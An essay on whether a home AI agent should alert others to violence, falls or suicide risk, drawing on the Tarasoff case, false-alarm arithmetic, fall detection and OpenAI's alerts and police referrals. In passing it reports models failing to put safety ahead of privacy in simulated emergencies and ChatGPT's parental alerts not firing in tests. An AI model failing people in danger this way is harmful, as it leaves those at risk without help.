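In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to help get Poddar committed. Officers detained him, thought he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take further action. No one warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

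Her parents sued. In 1974 the Supreme Court of California held that the therapists had a duty to warn her. The court then reheard the case, and *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) set out a broader duty to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, a therapist might have to warn the victim, notify the police or take other steps.

People generally have no legal duty to control a stranger or to warn those the stranger may hurt. The court made an exception for the therapists because of their relationship with their patient. It rejected the claim against the campus police, who had also heard about the danger but had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff.

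The American Psychiatric Association argued that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court accepted that prediction is difficult, but thought the lives that warnings might save justified the risk of giving unnecessary ones. It also recognized that patients often voice threats but seldom carry them out. A therapist should therefore break a confidence only when necessary to avert danger, and reveal as little as possible.

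Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He objected to holding therapists liable for violence they *should* have predicted. California's legislature later moved towards his view. A 1985 law limits the duty to cases in which a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

Mandatory reporting laws in every American state require certain professionals, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected child abuse, and some states, including Texas, require everyone to report it. Most states have similar laws about older or dependent adults. A reasonable suspicion is usually enough, because trained officials are responsible for investigating. In 2022, about 3.1 million American children were the subject of an investigation or a similar response, and officials identified about 18% of them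 as victims. The officials surely missed some abuse, but many families went through a frightening process for no benefit.

### Whether the same reasons apply to a home agent

The California court judged therapists by the skill and care their profession ordinarily shows, but companies that make home agents have no comparable standard. A language model may contain more facts about domestic violence than most psychologists know. But a psychologist has usually spent hours talking to the patient, and the agent may have only a shout and a thud as evidence. Moods are also hard to infer from faces and voices, so the agent can't make up for the lack of evidence by judging who sounds dangerous.

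Models can misjudge clearer cases too. Shen and colleagues tested models in simulated emergencies, and two older ones, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, failed more than 15% of the time to put safety ahead of privacy. Newer models would probably do better.

Accountability is a bigger problem because nobody can discipline an agent. A therapist who ignores a threat or needlessly breaks a patient's confidence can lose a license or face a lawsuit. For an agent, the company that runs it has to hold the duty to warn and answer for both kinds of mistake.

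The relationship is the hardest part to assess. The agent spends more time around Ruth than any doctor does, and it may be the only witness to her fall. But she didn't choose it as her confidant, and its maker's contract is with Dan. If Leo regularly tells the agent his troubles, their relationship is closer to therapy, and he may reasonably expect both discretion and help. These differences suggest that a home agent's duty to warn should be narrower than a therapist's and depend mainly on how clear the danger is.

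### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose violence occurs on 1 in 1,000 monitored nights, and the agent detects 95% of these cases but raises a false alarm on 1% of the other nights. These figures are illustrative, and a real detector could easily do worse.

Over 100,000 nights, 100 are violent, and the agent detects 95 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 nights, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real. If a million homes used this agent and it called the police after every alarm, every night officers would visit almost 10,000 homes where there had been no violence.

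The agent could wait for more evidence before acting. How much this helps depends on the evidence.

| What the agent needs before it acts | Real alarms left | False alarms left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first alarm only | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| A second signal with unrelated errors | 76 | 20 | 79% |
| A second signal that often makes the same mistake | 76 | 500 | 13% |
| The person says she needs help | 38 | 20 | 66% |

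Both kinds of second signal appear in 80% of the real cases. The kind whose errors are unrelated to the first signal's also appears in 2% of the false alarms, while the kind whose errors are related appears in half of them. A shouting detector and a thud detector probably make related errors, since an action film would set off both. The last row assumes that 40% of victims dare to say yes when the agent asks, and that 2% of other people say yes by mistake.

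Each check also misses some real violence. If Maya says no or doesn't answer, the chance that the alarm was real falls only from about 9% to 5.5%, because many frightened people would also say no. The agent shouldn't call the police then, but it shouldn't conclude that she is safe either.

Silence is much more informative after a suspected fall. If Ruth doesn't answer after 60% of the same 95 real alarms and 3% of the 999 false ones (perhaps because she has taken out her hearing aid), then 57 real alarms and 30 false ones go unanswered. About two-thirds of the unanswered alarms are therefore real, which is easily enough to justify sending someone to knock on the door.

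The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often violence occurs in the home. If it occurred on one night in 20, 83% of the first detector's alarms there would be real. The agent could know that violence was more likely in that home if Maya had told it that Dan had hit her before, and she could also tell it then what she wanted it to do.

### Automatic calls after a fall

Fall detection is the most established form of automatic warning, and the need for it is clear. In a 2008 study of people over 90 in Cambridge, England, Jane Fleming and Carol Brayne found that 30% of those who fell during the study year had lain on the floor for an hour or more. Many had call alarms but usually didn't use them, even when they were on the floor for a long time.

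An Apple Watch that detects a hard fall taps the wearer's wrist and sounds an alarm, giving the wearer a chance to respond first. If the wearer then stays still for about a minute, the watch treats the stillness as a second signal. It starts a countdown, calls the emergency services, and sends the wearer's location to contacts they have chosen.

Automatic calls still produce false alarms. In January 2023, emergency dispatchers in Colorado received dozens of calls in one weekend from phones and watches that had mistaken skiers' falls for car crashes. Those calls came from a different Apple feature, but a home agent could cause the same problem if it called an ambulance whenever it mistook Leo dropping his school bag for an emergency.

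### Alerts about suicide

AI companies have begun to warn people outside a conversation when a user seems to be in danger. OpenAI started with parents. Its *Introducing parental controls* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's alerts will sometimes be false, but argues that alerting parents is better than staying silent.

Before OpenAI can alert a parent about a teenager's use of ChatGPT, the two have to link their accounts. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that trained reviewers check any serious concern about self-harm before the company alerts the parent. The alert describes the type of concern but doesn't quote or summarize the conversation. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent will be notified. In July 2026 the company extended the alerts to cover teenagers it bans over violence, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI will start notifying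 parents if their teen has been kicked off*. A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) added alerts about eating disorders.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adult users nominate one adult, who must accept the role. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Human reviewers then aim to decide within an hour whether to send the contact a short message. This is a good model for a home agent because the person at risk chooses who will be told. However, Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that setting up the feature could be difficult for someone already in crisis.

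Critics have also questioned whether the alerts to parents work. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers posing as teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no parent received an alert. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, adds that some of these conversations lasted an hour. The testers received four alerts in all, each on an account that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. When clinicians thought ChatGPT should name a crisis line, it did so in 23% of responses after the teen mode launched, down from 33% before.

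OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). OpenAI's help page warns that alerts can take a few hours to start working after accounts are linked. Fowler, who works with the institute, says OpenAI disclosed the delay only after the tests, and that some failures came well after that period. The delay could explain many of the missing alerts, so the tests don't show how often the system fails on accounts that have been linked for longer. But a parent who links accounts after a frightening evening may have no protection that night.

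Scale makes the problem harder. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. That was 1.2 million of its 800 million users. A filter with the error rates in the violence example would flag about nine million people a week, and only one in eight of those flags would be correct. No small team could read all those conversations, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up.

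### When a company contacts the police

OpenAI also refers some users to the police, but in its best-known case it decided not to. In June 2025 its systems flagged an account for content about violence, and reviewers banned the user. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral. In February 2026, the user allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

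OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria, which no longer require a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account today, but that is easy to say in hindsight, and the letter doesn't include the number of harmless users who had written similar things.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's website, proposes requiring companies to report clear threats and having an independent body of experts decide borderline cases. It concedes that a reporting law might not have settled the Tumbler Ridge case, where the threat was not clearly imminent. Independent experts would still be useful, because a company that has just faced a scandal has a strong incentive to report too much. But the experts would need hours or days to decide a case, and Ruth may have only minutes.

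### Ruth has fallen and does not answer

One afternoon a sensor detects a fall in the bathroom. The agent should first ask Ruth aloud whether she is all right, and repeat the question after a short wait. If she says she is fine, it should do nothing more. If she doesn't answer, it should ask the nearest person, who may well be Ana, to check on her. If nobody can reach Ruth quickly, it should call an ambulance.

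Dan may be the wrong person to tell first because he is at work. He could be in a meeting with his phone switched off, and an agent that waited for him to approve the ambulance would delay help. In some homes, the account holder may also have caused the fall. The agent can tell Dan afterwards if Ruth has chosen him as a contact.

The agent could tell the ambulance service, "A 78-year-old woman is on the bathroom floor and has not answered for two minutes." Ana needs less detail. Neither needs to know how often Ruth uses the bathroom or to hear a guess about Parkinson's disease. If Ruth wants paramedics to know which medicines she takes, she can store a list for them in advance. She should also be able to see later whom the agent contacted and what it told them.

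This is the easiest of the three cases because the agent is responding to something physical, Ruth can't give an instruction, and most false alarms result in nothing worse than a knock on the door.

### Leo says he is thinking of suicide

Leo's case begins with his own words, so the agent doesn't have to infer his mood from his face. It should talk to him before it tells anyone else. It can ask whether he is safe at the moment, and whether he has a plan and the means to carry it out. In 2005 Madelyn Gould and colleagues reported a randomized study of 2,342 high school students that found no sign that asking about suicide puts the idea into a teenager's head. Students whose survey asked about it were no more distressed afterwards than the others.

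If Leo has no plan and is not in immediate danger, the agent should give him a crisis line's number and help him tell an adult he trusts, perhaps an aunt, a school counselor or Maya. Contacting his parents whenever he has dark thoughts would probably teach him to hide them.

If a 15-year-old intends to hurt himself that night, he shouldn't be able to stop the agent from getting help. The agent should tell him what it is about to do, as ChatGPT does before it alerts a trusted contact, and then alert a safe adult who can get to him. For a boy named Leo, the alert could be "Leo may be about to hurt himself. Please go to him now and don't leave him alone." The adult doesn't need to see the conversation or know Leo's reasons. If no one can stay with him, or he has already hurt himself, the agent should call emergency services.

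Those reasons may involve Dan. Leo may be afraid of him, or may have told the agent that he is gay and expects his father to throw him out. ChatGPT's controls let a teenager link with only one parent at a time, so if Dan had set them up, the alert would go to him and not to Maya. A home agent should let Leo name at least two adults in advance, and Dan should not be able to change the list. The agent should also explain the limits of its confidentiality before Leo confides in it, as therapists do with teenage patients.

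### The agent hears what may be Dan hitting Maya

The kitchen microphone picks up a man shouting, a heavy thud and a woman crying. Dan may have hit Maya, or he may have dropped a pan on his foot and sworn while she was upset about something else. Going by the illustrative figures, an alarm based on sounds like these would probably be false.

The agent must not alert Dan. Even a routine notification such as "loud noise in the kitchen" would show him that the system had heard, and he might take it out on Maya or delete the recording. The agent shouldn't ask Maya aloud whether she needs help either, because Dan may be standing next to her.

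Domestic abuse services generally advise friends and neighbors to speak to the victim before contacting the police. Officers may find nothing they can act on and leave her alone with a man who thinks she called them. She may also have a safety plan that depends on his not suspecting anything. The usual exception is immediate danger, when Refuge and others advise people in Britain to call 999.

A survey published by Carrie Lippy and colleagues in 2020 supports this caution. It covered nearly 2,500 people who had contacted America's National Domestic Violence Hotline. More than a third had avoided seeking help from someone for fear that the person would have to report the abuse. Most of those whose situation had been reported said the report made things much worse. People who contact a hotline may have had worse experiences than other victims, but they are the people such reports are meant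 to help.

Police action can do harm even when the violence is real. In an experiment in Milwaukee in the late 1980s, officers arrested a random selection of suspects and only warned the rest. When Lawrence Sherman and Heather Harris followed up 1,125 victims more than 20 years later, those whose partners had been arrested were 64% more likely to have died. Very few of the deaths were murders, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

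The agent should therefore let Maya decide in advance. She could choose a phrase that makes it call the police silently, and set this up where Dan can't see it. Similarly, someone in Britain who calls 999 from a mobile phone but can't speak safely can press 55 to reach the police. If Maya shouts for help, the agent should treat that as a request and act on it, even if she has arranged nothing.

The remaining possibility is that she can't ask. If the shouting stops and a sensor shows somebody lying motionless on the kitchen floor, the situation is much like Ruth's fall, and the agent should call an ambulance. It should not speak aloud to check whether she answers. It should tell the dispatcher that it detected shouting and a thud, and that a person is on the floor and not moving. It shouldn't claim that Dan attacked Maya, because its evidence doesn't establish that. The dispatcher needs to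 know about the shouting to decide whether to send police as well.

If nobody is lying injured and Maya has not asked for help, the agent should not contact anyone. It could still offer every adult in every home the same private page of advice about abuse, so that Dan would learn nothing about Maya from finding it. But adults can't leave it to a child to decide whether to seek protection, so if Dan seemed to be hitting Leo, trained people at the company should review the evidence and report a well-founded suspicion to child protection services, without notifying Dan.

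### Should the agent ever report on its own initiative?

Some people would prefer an agent that never contacts anyone unless a resident asks it to. That rule is easy to understand, and a controlling partner or a government would find it hard to exploit. It might also encourage people to seek help. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide, had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her parents, her best friend or her therapist, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). A warning might have saved her, but if she had expected one, she might not have told ChatGPT either.

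Therapy provides some evidence for this worry. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that had adopted different versions of the Tarasoff duty at different times. He estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients stopped confiding or therapists avoided dangerous ones. The estimate is uncertain because states differ in many other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that more warnings mean fewer deaths.

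This argument is strong for Leo's passing thoughts and Maya's relationship but weak for Ruth, because hardly anyone would hide a fall for fear that the agent might call an ambulance. A rule of complete silence would leave her on the floor to protect a secret she almost certainly doesn't want kept. Germany and France make it a crime for a bystander to ignore someone in serious danger when helping would be safe. Those laws apply to people, but they suggest that many societies expect at least some help from anyone present.

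A more serious objection is that a duty to warn could give companies a reason to monitor everything. If a company were liable for violence it *should* have detected, its lawyers would want microphones in every room and a model checking the audio for threats. Mosk's narrower version of the Tarasoff duty avoids most of this problem. The company would have to act on a danger its system had actually recognized, but it would have no duty to search for one. It could then leave a microphone out of Maya's bedroom without risking a lawsuit over what the microphone might have picked up.

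The duty to warn should be narrow. The agent should act without permission only when there is strong evidence of an immediate threat to someone's life and that person is a child or can't decide for themselves. If it is safe to do so, the agent should ask the person first. It should then contact someone who can help, whether or not that is the account holder.

Even a narrow duty can expand, as OpenAI's did after Tumbler Ridge, so outsiders need a way to check how a company applies it. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The number alone can't show whether the company reports too many people or too few. Companies that make home agents should also publish how many alerts were false, how many emergencies they later learned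 they had missed, and how often a warning harmed someone.
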